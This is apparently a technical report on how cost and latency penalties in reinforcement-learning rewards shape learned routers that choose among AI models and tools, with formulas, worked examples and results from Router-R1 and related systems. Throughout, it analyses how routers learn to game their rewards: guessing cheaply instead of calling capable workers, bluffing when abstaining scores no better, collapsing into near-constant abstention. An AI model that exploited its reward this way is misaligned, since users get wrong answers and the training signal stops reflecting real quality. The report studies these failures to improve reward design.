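# Cost and latency in the rewards of learned routers that choose among AI models and tools

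## What a learned router does and how its spending is counted

A learned router is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to decide which other models or tools to call for a task, in what order, and when to stop and answer. The models it can call are its workers. Training changes only the router.

Designers build learned routers mostly to save money. OpenAI's late-2026 price list, *Flagship models*, puts its largest flagship at a hundred times the rate of its smallest, and many questions don't need the largest. A router rewarded only for right answers has no incentive to consider price, so designers add a penalty for money spent, time taken, or both. They have to set the penalty carefully, because a router can minimize it by guessing the answer without calling any model or tool.

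*Router-R1* (Zhang, Feng and You, 2025) includes a case study in which the router is asked whether *Maker of Men* or *Kentucky Kernels* had the director who was born first. Answering requires the names and birth dates of both directors. The router, a model of three billion parameters, could answer from memory at almost no cost, but with a fair chance of being wrong. It could pass the whole question to a small or large worker, or it could ask for the directors first and their birth dates second, then compare the dates itself. In the published run, a router trained with a penalty for cost first sent the question to the small worker, Llama 3.1 8B, which replied that it could find nothing on either film. The router then sent the same question to the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, got two names and two dates, and answered correctly. Whether the first call was a waste depends on how often the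 small worker can answer such questions, which the router is supposed to learn in training.

### From cascades to reinforcement learning

Routers of this kind had several predecessors. FrugalGPT (2023) was a cascade that started each query at a light model and moved it up to more capable ones when needed. HybridLLM (2024) predicted how hard a query was and chose between a small and a large model within a quality budget set by the user. RouteLLM (2024) learned to choose between a strong and a weak model from human preference data. Other 2024 routers, such as RouterDC and GraphRouter, learned from the scores of many candidate models on the same query. Tsai and Tran (2026), in *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB*, point out that this requires running all those models to get the scores, and often relabeling and retraining when the pool changes.

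Routers trained by reinforcement learning, such as Router-R1, arrived in 2025. They can make several calls in a row and reason in between. In *xRouter*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a router that either answers directly or delegates. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained one that can use web search, a code interpreter and other models. These routers chose among models such as Llama 3.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, so the results are evidence about rewards but little evidence of what today's models can do.

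### Rollouts, rewards and advantages

A router's policy assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the text so far. Training samples complete attempts, called rollouts, from the current policy, each running from the question to the final answer. In ToolOrchestra, the router reasons, names a tool and its parameters, and reads the result, repeating these steps for at most 50 turns. A program then gives the whole rollout one number, the reward, and an update to the policy makes the choices in high-reward rollouts more probable.

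The outcome reward, which is the part of the reward for correctness, is usually 1 or 0 and depends only on the final answer. A router can therefore earn it with faulty reasoning, as another of the Router-R1 case studies shows. The question was which of two films had the director who died earlier. The worker gave death dates in October 2017 and August 2018. The router wrote that the second director had died later, concluded from this that he had died earlier, and named his film. This matched the reference answer, so under exact-match scoring it earns the same outcome reward as a correct derivation, and a lucky guess usually costs less.

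ToolOrchestra turns rewards into updates with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and xRouter uses a variant of it. For each question the policy produces a group of rollouts, and each rollout τ with reward R(τ) gets an advantage:

A(τ) = (R(τ) − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

Training makes a rollout's choices more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose a group has eight rollouts, four right with a reward of 1 and four wrong with a reward of 0, and there is no cost term. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Now suppose all eight are right, and a small cost term leaves four with a reward of 1.00 and four with 0.98. The mean is 0.99, the standard deviation is 0.01, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore give a trivial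 saving on an easy question the same effect on training as the difference between right and wrong on a hard one.

Some training recipes limit this. Su and colleagues discard groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.1. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. Router-R1 uses an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which estimates the expected reward with a second trained network, whereas GRPO uses the group's mean.

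### Counting money

Providers bill by the token, a word or piece of a word, with separate rates for what goes in and what comes out. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, write the cost of a single call as:

cost = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

A rollout's cost is the total cost of its calls. At OpenAI's list prices, a call with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 3.5 cents on gpt-6-astra ($10 and $50 per million tokens) and 0.035 cents on gpt-6-luna ($0.10 and $0.50). Tools can have their own fees. A web search costs one cent, not counting the tokens it returns, which is about as much as 29 of those gpt-6-luna calls.

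Spending measured in tokens differs from spending measured in dollars. An agent resends its growing conversation at every step, and providers charge much less for text they have already processed and cached. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down coding-agent runs at Kimi K3's list prices. At low thinking effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the dollars, while output made up under 4% of the tokens but 54% of the dollars. A penalty per token would therefore mostly discourage long conversations, while a penalty per dollar would fall most heavily on long replies.

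Listed prices also don't reliably show which model is cheaper to use. Reasoning models produce hidden thinking tokens before the visible answer, and providers bill those as output. Chen and colleagues compared eight models on nine tasks, and in 55 of 252 pairings the model with the lower listed price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash, listed at 78% less than GPT-5.2, cost 22% more in total. On one competition problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 used a few hundred thinking tokens and Gemini used more than 11,000. Setting the cost of thinking tokens to zero removed 70% of these reversals. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a higher rate from the same line of work, about one in three of 336 comparisons.

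A reward therefore has to use the actual bill, but the bill is noisy. When Chen and colleagues repeated the same query to the same model, the number of thinking tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7, so the same routing choice on the same question can earn quite different rewards.

Another question is whether the reward counts the cost of the router's own tokens. Zhang and colleagues charge Router-R1 only for the output of the models it calls, at a rate that depends on each model's size. Qian and colleagues add up the cost of external calls and some fixed overheads. Under either scheme, a router that answers from memory is charged almost nothing, however many tokens it generates first, and this makes guessing look better than it is.

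Lee and colleagues count the GPU time for their router FLyBy's own tokens as a cost, along with its calls to stronger models. This can favor calling a stronger model, since looking up a theorem may cost less than deriving it. On a set of hard problems, the untrained four-billion-parameter base model, working without calls to other models, cost $0.01063 per eight attempts and solved 21% of the problems at least once. The trained router cost $0.00742, including its calls, and solved 46%. Not all of the saving comes from training, since offering the base model the query tool lowered its cost to $0.00668, though it then solved only 24%.

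Counting calls without accounting for their length also misstates spending, because hard questions tend to be long. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) give an arithmetic example in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*. If a router sends 2% of requests to a model 25 times as expensive as the one that handles the rest, the bill seems to fall by a factor of almost 17 compared with sending everything to the expensive model. But if those 2% each use 100 times as many tokens as the others, the bill falls by a factor of only 1.46.

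### Counting time

The usual measure of latency is wall-clock time, the time between the question and the final answer. Su and colleagues penalize it in a separate term from monetary cost, and their results show why one term could not represent both. They averaged cost and time over Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and FRAMES, whose questions each draw on several Wikipedia articles. Claude Opus 4.1 without tools cost 27.4 cents and took 8.2 minutes per question. The trained router took the same time but cost 9.2 cents, about a third as much.

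Providers also sell speed directly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from late 2026, lists the model at $8 and $40 per million tokens, or twice that in a mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI halves the price of batch jobs that run over a 24-hour period. If the reward penalized only monetary cost, a router with these options would always score higher by choosing the slower one.

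Parallel calls separate cost and latency further, because cost includes every worker's calls, while latency depends only on the slowest chain of dependent calls, known as the critical path. The LAMaS system penalises latency along this path. Qian and colleagues log xRouter's wall-clock times but leave them out of its reward.

### Putting dollars beside a 0-or-1 score

The cost of a question in raw dollars is too small to subtract directly from a correctness score. In the xRouter experiments on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a system with GPT-5 as its untrained router scored 97% at about $0.021 per question. With the small open model GPT-OSS-20B as the router, it scored 87% at about $0.0004. The first system spent about fifty times as much per question, but subtracting the costs in dollars would change the difference in reward by only about 0.02.

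A fixed multiplier does not suit both small and large costs. Multiplying every dollar by ten would turn the two cents into a noticeable 0.2, but Claude Opus 4.1 with basic tools cost 76 cents per question in the ToolOrchestra experiments, and the same multiplier would subtract 7.6 from a score that cannot exceed 1. Designers therefore rescale the cost first, usually to a range from 0 to 1, and they do it in several ways.

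The simplest method is to divide the cost by a fixed cap on spending per turn, which xRouter offers as an option. Each cent then counts the same on every question and throughout training. But someone has to choose the cap, and a cap far above typical spending makes the cost term negligible again.

Tsai and Tran, whose router is a small prediction network and not a language model, scale cost as log(1 + c) / log(1 + C), where c is the cost of the call and C is the highest cost in the dataset. They use the logarithm to keep large differences in cost between models from destabilising training. Its effect depends on the unit of cost, because log(1 + c) is almost equal to c when c is far below 1. If costs are in dollars and the maximum is two cents, the logarithm has almost no effect, and a call that costs a fiftieth of the maximum scores 0.02. If costs are in hundredths of a cent, the same call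 scores 0.30.

Router-R1 scales each new cost against percentiles of recent costs. The training program keeps the last 1,000 costs, takes square roots, and measures where each new cost falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of that record. It clips anything outside that range and inverts the result so that cheap calls score high. A few extreme costs can't stretch this scale, but it changes during training. As the router shifts calls towards cheaper workers, the 95th percentile falls, and a call that once counted as moderate becomes an expensive one. If recent costs are nearly identical, every rollout gets a neutral 0.5, so the cost term provides no training signal.

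ToolOrchestra scales each rollout's cost by the minimum and maximum within a batch of rollouts on the same task. The cheapest rollout gets 1 and the most expensive gets 0, and if all cost the same, the cost term drops out. A task that is expensive under every approach therefore doesn't lower the reward, which seems right. The drawback is that a gap of a tenth of a cent between the cheapest and most expensive rollouts counts as much as a gap of a dollar.

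*Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (2026) takes the minimum and maximum over the pool of workers instead. It combines each model's input and output prices according to the expected mix of tokens, then places the result on a scale from the cheapest model to the most expensive. This avoids predicting reply length, but the scale therefore misses every price reversal of the kind Chen and colleagues found.

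The rescaled cost is then given a weight, written λ or α, which sets how much correctness a given saving is worth and therefore the break-even point between two workers. Weights from different systems are not directly comparable, because the same λ of 0.5 can penalize a call very differently on a capped dollar scale than on a within-batch scale.

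## How a charge for cost changes the best choice

A router should pay for a better worker only if the extra chance of a right answer is worth the extra money. How that comparison comes out depends on whether the reward also charges for failed attempts. Let p be the chance that a routing choice ends in a right answer, c its rescaled cost and λ the cost weight. An additive reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts λc in both cases, so its expected value is

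p − λc

A gated reward gives K − λc for a right answer, where K is a fixed bonus, and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected value is

p(K − λc)

If costs vary between attempts, c is the average cost. In the gated form, c is the average over successful attempts only. Router-R1 uses the additive form, a weighted sum of correctness and cheapness. Qian and colleagues use the gated form for xRouter.

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, proved that the additive form gives the best answers for a fixed average budget per question. For some λ, the best policy picks, on every question, the model with the highest estimated quality minus λ times its estimated cost. When two models tie, the policy may have to choose between them at random to use up the budget exactly. In their example, two models cost 0.9 and 1 and have estimated qualities of 0.8 and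 0.9 on generic questions. With λ = 1, both models score −0.1, and the router sends 70% of those questions to the cheaper one.

### Break-even weights

Take a cheap worker with success chance p₁ and cost c₁, and a strong worker with a higher chance p₂ and a higher cost c₂. Setting their expected rewards equal gives the weight at which the router should switch from the strong worker to the cheap one:

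additive: λ = (p₂ − p₁) / (c₂ − c₁)

gated: λ = K(p₂ − p₁) / (p₂c₂ − p₁c₁)

The gated formula and the worked examples below were derived for this report from the published rewards. The numbers in the examples are hypothetical.

Under the additive reward, the strong worker is the better choice when the difference in success chances, p₂ − p₁, exceeds the weighted difference in cost, λ(c₂ − c₁). Under the gated reward, it is the better choice when the ratio of success chances, p₂/p₁, exceeds (K − λc₁)/(K − λc₂). A rise from 2% to 20% is a smaller difference than a rise from 60% to 85% (18 points versus 25) but a much larger ratio (10 versus about 1.4).

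The table covers a medium question and a hard question, each with the same three options and K = 1. The last two columns give the expected reward at λ = 5.

| Question | Choice | p | c | Additive | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Guess | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Medium | Cheap worker | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Medium | Strong worker | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Hard | Guess | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
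| Hard | Cheap worker | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Hard | Strong worker | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.10 |

The two rewards give similar results on the medium question. The best choice switches from the strong worker to the cheap one at λ = 2.78 under the additive reward and at 3.16 under the gated one, so at λ = 5 the cheap worker is best under both. The results differ more on the hard question. Under the additive reward, the best choice switches from the strong worker to the cheap one at λ = 1.67, and then at 3 to having the router guess, even though its guess will be wrong 98% of the time. Under the gated reward, the strong worker remains the best choice until λ reaches 7.69.

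The gap arises because the gated reward charges only for calls that succeed. Its expected value is pK − λpc, so the expected charge is λpc, compared with λc under the additive reward. The strong worker succeeds on the hard question one time in five, so a call that costs 0.10 counts as 0.02 on average. The less likely a call is to succeed, the smaller the share of its cost that the gated reward counts.

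Qian and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the router stays free to use premium models when a question is difficult. But the gated reward can lead the router to spend money on the wrong questions. With 100 questions of each kind, the gated choice at λ = 5 gets 60 medium and 20 hard questions right, for a total cost of 11. Sending the medium questions to the strong worker and the hard ones to the cheap worker costs the same but gets 85 medium and 5 hard questions right, raising the total from 80 to 90. An additive reward with λ between 1.67 and 2.78 leads to this better allocation. A gated reward cannot do so at any λ, because any λ high enough to move the hard questions to the cheap worker also moves the medium ones there.

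Either reward can also rank a right answer below a wrong one. At λ = 10, a right answer from the strong worker earns nothing, and above that it earns less than a free wrong answer. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) object to additive step penalties for this reason in *CARE-PO*, and instead multiply correctness by a bounded efficiency factor that can't fall to zero. To prevent this in the gated form, the designer must keep λc below K for every cost the router can incur. Only the ratio λ/K affects the ranking, because doubling both λ and K doubles every reward.

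Under an additive penalty of λ per step, another step is worth taking if it raises the chance of success by more than λ. *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* (2026) tests such a penalty on an agent that searches through images. A weight of 0.02 shortened the agent's searches at about the same accuracy, and a weight of 0.05 lowered accuracy. One would expect this if many of the agent's useful steps each raised its chance of success by between two and five percentage points.

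All of this assumes an accurate p, but routers estimate it badly for individual questions. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Even the best configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle that picks a model with a right answer whenever there is one. Questions that few of the models could answer made up 9% to 43% of the benchmarks and accounted for 53% to 81% of the shortfall. The routers had mostly learned which models are good on average.

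In the worked example, if a router can't tell medium from hard questions, the average success chances it works with would be 0.16, 0.33 and 0.53. Under the additive reward, it would send everything to the strong worker up to λ = 2.22 and everything to the cheap one just above that, so a small change in λ would look like a collapse. Most of the methods that Lu and colleagues tested choose a model from the question alone. A router that reads one worker's reply before deciding on the next call has more information.

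### What group-relative training does to the charge

The break-even weights describe the policy with the highest expected reward, but training uses small groups of rollouts rather than expected rewards. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which can completely remove the effect of the cost weight.

Suppose all four rollouts in a group are wrong, at costs of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Their additive rewards are 0, −0.1λ, −0.2λ and −0.5λ, with a mean of −0.2λ and a standard deviation of 0.187λ. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, so the advantages are about +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60 for any positive λ. Training therefore makes the cheapest wrong answer more probable, as strongly at λ = 0.001 as at λ = 5. Under a gated reward, all four rollouts earn 0, so the group has no effect. This protects against learning to guess, but training on a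 question the router never solves also does nothing to reduce its use of the strong worker.

All-wrong groups are common on hard questions. With eight rollouts on the hard question above, a group is all wrong 17% of the time if every rollout uses the strong worker, 66% if every rollout uses the cheap one, and 85% if every rollout guesses. So under an additive reward, each shift toward cheaper choices produces more groups in which rewards differ only by cost.

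In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) derived the same cancellation for penalties on the length of a model's reasoning. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on math problems with a reward of correctness minus 0.3 times the fraction of the token limit used. After 400 steps, the average response had shrunk from 5,553 tokens to 3,279, while accuracy on MATH-500 had fallen only slightly, from 88.8% to 86.8%. By step 1,200, the average response was 561 tokens and accuracy was 68.0%. All eight methods they tested with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed in this way, compared with one in six of the others.

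Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that even a weight of 0.01 on wrong answers led to collapse, but the reward formula printed for that experiment gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, the reverse of what their analysis assumes. A normalized advantage in a group of G rollouts can't exceed √(G − 1), or about 3.9 for their groups of 16, so they are wrong to argue that advantages grow without limit as the lengths in a group become similar. The cancellation alone is enough to explain the damage.

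*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) shows the same pattern in a different kind of model, one that generates queries. It compares several rewards, each used to train the same starting model, whose quality was 65.5%. With an additive length penalty, quality first rose to 72.8% while the median reasoning length fell to six tokens. With more training, the model almost stopped reasoning, and quality ended at 64.8%, lower than before training. Training for quality alone ended at 73.2%.

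FLyBy's training does not divide by the standard deviation, so λ matters again. The advantages in the all-wrong group become 0.2λ, 0.1λ, 0 and −0.3λ, so a small λ has a small effect on training. ToolOrchestra discards groups with a standard deviation below 0.1, which also makes λ matter, but more crudely. It would drop this group at λ = 0.5 and keep it at full strength at λ = 1. RouteWeaver and ReCal instead separate the training signals for correctness and cost.

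If all the rollouts are right, the additive and gated rewards coincide when K = 1, and cost alone decides which rollout scores higher, however small the savings. Charging for cost is meant to do this on easy questions, but what the router learns there can spread to harder ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues trained from two random starts with a reward that encouraged shorter answers only when they were correct. One run kept 84.4% accuracy with 59% fewer tokens, while the other's accuracy fell to 59.6%. A gate therefore removes the pressure to cut cost when every rollout in a group is wrong, but it doesn't rule out a collapse in accuracy.

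When a group contains both right and wrong answers, a gated reward can cause training to discourage a right one. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three right and three wrong answers, where a length penalty reduces the rewards of the right ones to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The group's mean is then 0.255, and the advantage of the longest right answer drops from about +1 to −0.17. A right answer keeps a positive advantage only if its reward is above the group's mean. The mean is low when few rollouts succeed, so even an expensive right answer usually stays above it, but when nearly all succeed, a moderate charge is enough to push a right answer below the mean.

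The break-even point also moves during training because success rates change. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied models that could take a sure reward b or make an attempt that earns reward r with probability p. The attempt is worth more when pr > b. They subtracted the group's mean reward but did not divide by the standard deviation, and they note that dividing would shift the threshold. In seven settings, no run that began with pr > b ended up always taking the sure reward.

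Some runs that began slightly below the threshold also ended up making the attempt, because the model got better at it. On one logic task where pr began at 95% of b, four runs first shifted toward the sure payoff, then returned to making the attempt on 68% to 85% of the test items. In a control, attempts were rewarded at random with the starting probability, so improvement did not raise the reward, and all four runs settled on the sure payoff.

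This probably means that the starting success rates matter most for a router that only forwards questions. Its workers don't change, so the success rate of a forwarded question can't improve, as in the control. A router that learns to split questions up or check replies can raise p and may lose an early preference for guessing. Bottman and Oblomkov also tried rewarding attempts generously at first and cutting the reward later. On a harder version of the task, the model still gave the honest verdict on at least 67% of test items, against at most 47% when they trained with the lower reward from the start. A router could similarly begin with a low cost weight, which would be raised once it had learned to use its workers.

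### When guessing is rational

Guessing means answering from the router's own knowledge, or from a weak worker's reply, when a more expensive call would probably have been more accurate. A guess can still be the right choice if a mistake would do the user little harm, but judging that requires putting a value on the harm.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) defines the reward in dollars, as minus the sum of the bill, the latency times a price per second, and a price of error if the answer is wrong. Without the latency term, the expected reward is −(C + E(1 − p)), where C is the bill, E is the price of error, and p is the probability that the answer is right. Dividing by E and dropping the constant gives p − C/E, an additive reward with a weight of 1/E per dollar. No price of error produces a gated reward, because the user still pays for calls that fail.

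A cost weight therefore implies how much a mistake costs the user. If cost in the worked example is measured in dollars, λ = 5 means that a mistake costs 20 cents. On the hard question, the strong worker then charges 10 cents to raise the chance of success by 18 points, which is worth only 3.6 cents, so a user with those stakes should want the router to guess. If a mistake really costs a dollar, the right weight is 1 and the strong worker is the best choice on both questions. In that case, if the router guesses because λ was set to 5, the reward is at fault.

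If a reward divides cost by a fixed cap and multiplies the result by a weight λ, the implied price of a mistake is the cap divided by λ. For example, a cap of two cents and a λ of 0.5 imply a price of four cents. If the reward instead scales cost by a value that depends on the batch or on recent costs, the implied price changes with that value.

Real mistakes often cost far more. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of a mistaken medical diagnosis at $333, based on the size and frequency of malpractice payouts, which excludes harm to patients who never sue. Using 2025 models, they found that reasoning models were the better choice on difficult math problems once a mistake cost more than one cent, if waiting was free. At $10 per minute of waiting, the threshold rose to $10. They conclude that organizations automating meaningful work should usually pay for the most capable model. If they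 are right, frequent guessing by a router is more likely to result from a badly set reward than from a user who doesn't mind mistakes.

Even a weight λ that matches the user's stakes exactly doesn't prevent bad guessing, because when every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO reinforces the cheapest one at any λ. A designer who sees more guessing than the break-even weights predict should look at the normalization before changing the weight. Minimizing cost subject to a minimum accuracy avoids the need to put a value on errors, but if the minimum applies only to average accuracy, the router can still guess on the hard questions.

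### Questions with few possible answers

A router can guess right by luck, and how often it does depends on the form of the question. Suppose a strong worker with a cost of 0.10 knows the answer one time in five and otherwise picks at random. The table shows the weight on cost above which a free random guess has a higher expected reward than calling the worker.

| Answer format | Guess | Strong worker | Additive break-even | Gated break-even |
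|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Four options | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Open-ended | 0.00 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

The worker's knowledge is the same in all three rows. Going from an open-ended question to a yes-or-no question lowers the additive break-even by half and the gated break-even by five-sixths. A gate protects costly calls on hard questions only when guesses almost always fail, so multiple-choice training data removes most of that protection.

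Rewards that compare a rollout's cost with the lowest cost of any success can worsen the effect of lucky guesses. *SlimSearcher* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a correctness gate by efficiency scores, one of which compares a rollout's tool calls with the fewest calls in any successful rollout on the same question. The formula divides the number of extra calls by that minimum plus a tiny constant. If one rollout guesses right without calling a tool, the minimum is zero, the ratio becomes very large for any rollout that used a tool, and even correct answers from those rollouts score almost nothing, like wrong ones.

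For the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues kept only questions that the base model solved in some but not all of four attempts. This filter removes trivial and impossible questions, but a yes-or-no question that the model answers at random has an 88% chance of being kept. Their trained agents became cheaper and more accurate on most of the reported benchmarks, so the flaw may seldom matter on long research tasks, where a correct answer without any search is rare. It would affect a router much more if the router's own guesses were free and often right.

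CARE-PO, by Ye and colleagues, deals with luck more directly. It gives each training task a reference budget of tool calls and a checklist of evidence, and it adds the share of the evidence that a rollout never obtained to the rollout's cost. A right answer with no calls therefore has a cost of one full budget and earns a reward of 1.0. At the default setting, a right answer that gathers all the evidence with half the budget earns 1.23. But one that gathers all the evidence with one and a half times the budget earns only 0.77, which is still less than a lucky guess earns.

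### Letting the router abstain

In the examples so far, the router always has to answer, so a guess with a 2% chance of success is never worse than not answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models bluff because guessing can only help when "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines grade answers only as right or wrong.

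One proposed scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for abstaining, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering has a positive expected score only when p > t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at a threshold of 0.9.

Adding a penalty of w for a wrong answer to the additive reward affects the choice between workers as well as the decision to abstain. The expected reward becomes (1 + w)p − w − λc, which multiplies every break-even weight between workers by 1 + w. With w = 1 and λ still at 5, the strong worker scores 0.20 on the medium question, the cheap one 0.15 and a guess −0.40, so the router should now choose the strong worker instead of the cheap one. On the hard question every answer scores −0.95 or worse, so the router should abstain, whereas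 without the penalty it guessed.

A designer can get the same ranking without a penalty by rewarding abstention with t and reducing the cost weight to λ(1 − t). *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a version for a single model that can abstain at any token. Abstaining ends the attempt, earns a fixed reward and hands over to a fallback. The size of the reward controls how often the model abstains.

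A fixed reward for abstaining can lead a model to abstain almost always during training. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter search agent on questions that need several facts from Wikipedia. With no reward for abstaining, the agent learned to answer 49% of questions correctly. With a reward of 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% of them, although answering would have brought almost ten times as much reward once it had learned how.

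They attribute this to abstaining being much easier than a search of several steps. GRPO's rescaling probably contributes. In a group of eight with one abstention and seven wrong answers, the abstention gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, however small its reward. A single right answer among seven wrong ones gets the same advantage, but right answers are rare early in training, and the agent learns to abstain long before it finds them.

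First teaching the agent to search, using 5,000 examples from a stronger model, prevented the collapse. A reward of 0.20 for abstaining then led the agent to abstain on 24% of questions, and accuracy fell from 55% to 49%. Zhang, Fan and colleagues got a better result by tying the reward to how often the model had solved each question beforehand. At their preferred setting, abstaining earns 0.13 on a question the model had solved half the time and 0.45 on one it had almost never solved, and the reward falls if the agent abstains more than expected. Accuracy was then 53%, and 66% of the answers it gave were right, up from 56%. The scheme also prevented collapse in training from scratch, with 46% accuracy.

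A router can save money as well as prevent mistakes by abstaining before it makes the expensive call. Large models tend to fail on the same queries as small ones, so a small model's uncertainty helps predict whether a larger model would fail too. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) let the small models in a cascade abstain for the whole system, instead of leaving that to the last model. On average across six benchmarks, this reduced cost by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, and increased abstentions by 4.1%.

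Whether the user gains depends on what happens to the question next. Zellinger and Thomson give abstention its own price, such as the cost of passing the question to a human expert. If a mistake costs a dollar and the costs in the worked example are also in dollars, the strong worker's charge plus the expected cost of its mistakes is 25 cents on the medium question and 90 cents on the hard one. A router that can hand questions to a person for 50 cents should therefore give the medium question to a worker and send the hard one directly to the person.

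## Router-R1: correctness and cheapness in a weighted sum

Router-R1, released in 2025, uses the simplest form of the additive reward. Its router is a three-billion-parameter model, either Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.2, that can call six workers: Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Mixtral 8x22B. The router reasons in text, names a worker and writes a query for it. The training program inserts the worker's reply, and the router continues from there. It can make up to four calls before it answers. Zhang and colleagues trained the router with PPO on 14,000 questions. Half came from Natural Questions, which mostly asks for single facts, and half from HotpotQA, which asks questions that each require several facts. Training lasted at most 225 steps with a batch size of 64, or about one pass through the questions.

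The router's prompt describes each worker in a short paragraph, which GPT-4o wrote from the model's public documentation. According to the paper's abstract, these descriptions include pricing and latency, but the ones in its appendix give sizes and strengths and no prices. The router therefore has to learn from the reward which workers are expensive. Zhang and colleagues also added two new workers to the prompt without retraining, and average accuracy on four benchmarks rose slightly, from 45.8% to 46.3%. They ran this test on a router trained without a cost term, so it doesn't show whether a router that had learned to save money would avoid an expensive new worker.

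### The reward and its arithmetic

The reward adds three terms:

reward = format + (1 − α) × exact match + α × cost reward

The format term is 0 for a well-formed rollout and −1 for a malformed one, such as one with an unclosed tag or no final answer. The other two terms add nothing to a malformed rollout's reward, so that reward is always −1. Exact match is 1 if the answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise.

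The cost reward uses the moving scale described earlier. If r is the raw cost of a worker's output, then

cost reward = 1 − (√r − q₅) / (q₉₅ − q₅)

where q₅ and q₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of √r over the last 1,000 costs. After clipping, the cheapest rollouts earn 1 and the most expensive earn 0.

Zhang and colleagues call the reward hierarchical, with format ranked above correctness and correctness above cost. But the only rule they describe applies to malformed rollouts, so a well-formed wrong answer still earns its full cost reward.

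At α = 0.6, a right answer with no calls earns 1.0 and a wrong answer with no calls earns 0.6. A right answer at the top of the cost range earns only 0.4. These figures assume that a rollout with no calls has a raw cost of zero and gets the full cost reward, as the formula implies. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this case, but the format rules allow it because they require an answer and don't require a call. If the training program withheld the cost reward from rollouts without calls, a wrong answer with no calls would earn nothing, but a wrong answer from a very cheap worker could still earn close to 0.6.

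Dividing the reward by 1 − α gives the additive form p − λc, with λ = α/(1 − α). The weight λ is 1.5 at α = 0.6, 2.3 at 0.7, 4 at 0.8 and 9 at 0.9. At these weights, a call whose cost is a tenth of the way up the cost range is worth making only if it raises the chance of an exact match by at least 15, 23, 40 or 90 percentage points, respectively.

Few calls can do that. On Natural Questions, the untrained Qwen model gets 9.2% of answers right without any calls, and the router trained with no cost term gets 38.8%. If calls add about 30 points, they raise the reward at α = 0.6 only when they fall in the cheapest fifth of the range, and at α = 0.9 only in the cheapest 3%. The square root also increases the penalty on cheap calls. Once enough rollouts make no calls, the range starts at zero, and a call with 4% of the top cost sits a fifth of the way up. At α = 0.6, that call alone has to add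 30 points to offset its penalty.

*EvoRouter* (2026) caps the weighted cost penalty below 1, so every successful rollout earns a positive reward and every failed one earns zero or less. Router-R1 would also score right answers above wrong ones at any α below 0.5, but Zhang and colleagues tested only 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. This ordering would not rule out guessing, because both rewards still penalize failed calls, and a call that rarely helps can lower the expected reward.

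### Results at five cost weights

The table gives accuracy and average cost for the Qwen router on four benchmarks, with 500 test questions from each. PopQA questions require a single fact, while 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA questions require several. Costs are raw, in the paper's own units, and exclude input tokens and everything the router itself writes. The last four rows are baselines that use the same Qwen model without Router-R1's training.

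| System | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router-R1, α = 0 | 38.8% / 150.6 | 38.4% / 98.3 | 35.2% / 138.6 | 43.4% / 150.8 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.6 | 38.8% / 150.0 | 41.4% / 75.9 | 33.2% / 124.3 | 42.2% / 113.8 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.7 | 31.8% / 32.3 | 28.0% / 17.2 | 25.4% / 27.2 | 23.6% / 31.4 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.8 | 32.0% / 28.9 | 27.0% / 14.9 | 23.8% / 28.2 | 20.2% / 31.4 |
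| Router-R1, α = 0.9 | 24.4% / 5.5 | 23.4% / 5.3 | 18.6% / 5.3 | 25.2% / 6.5 |
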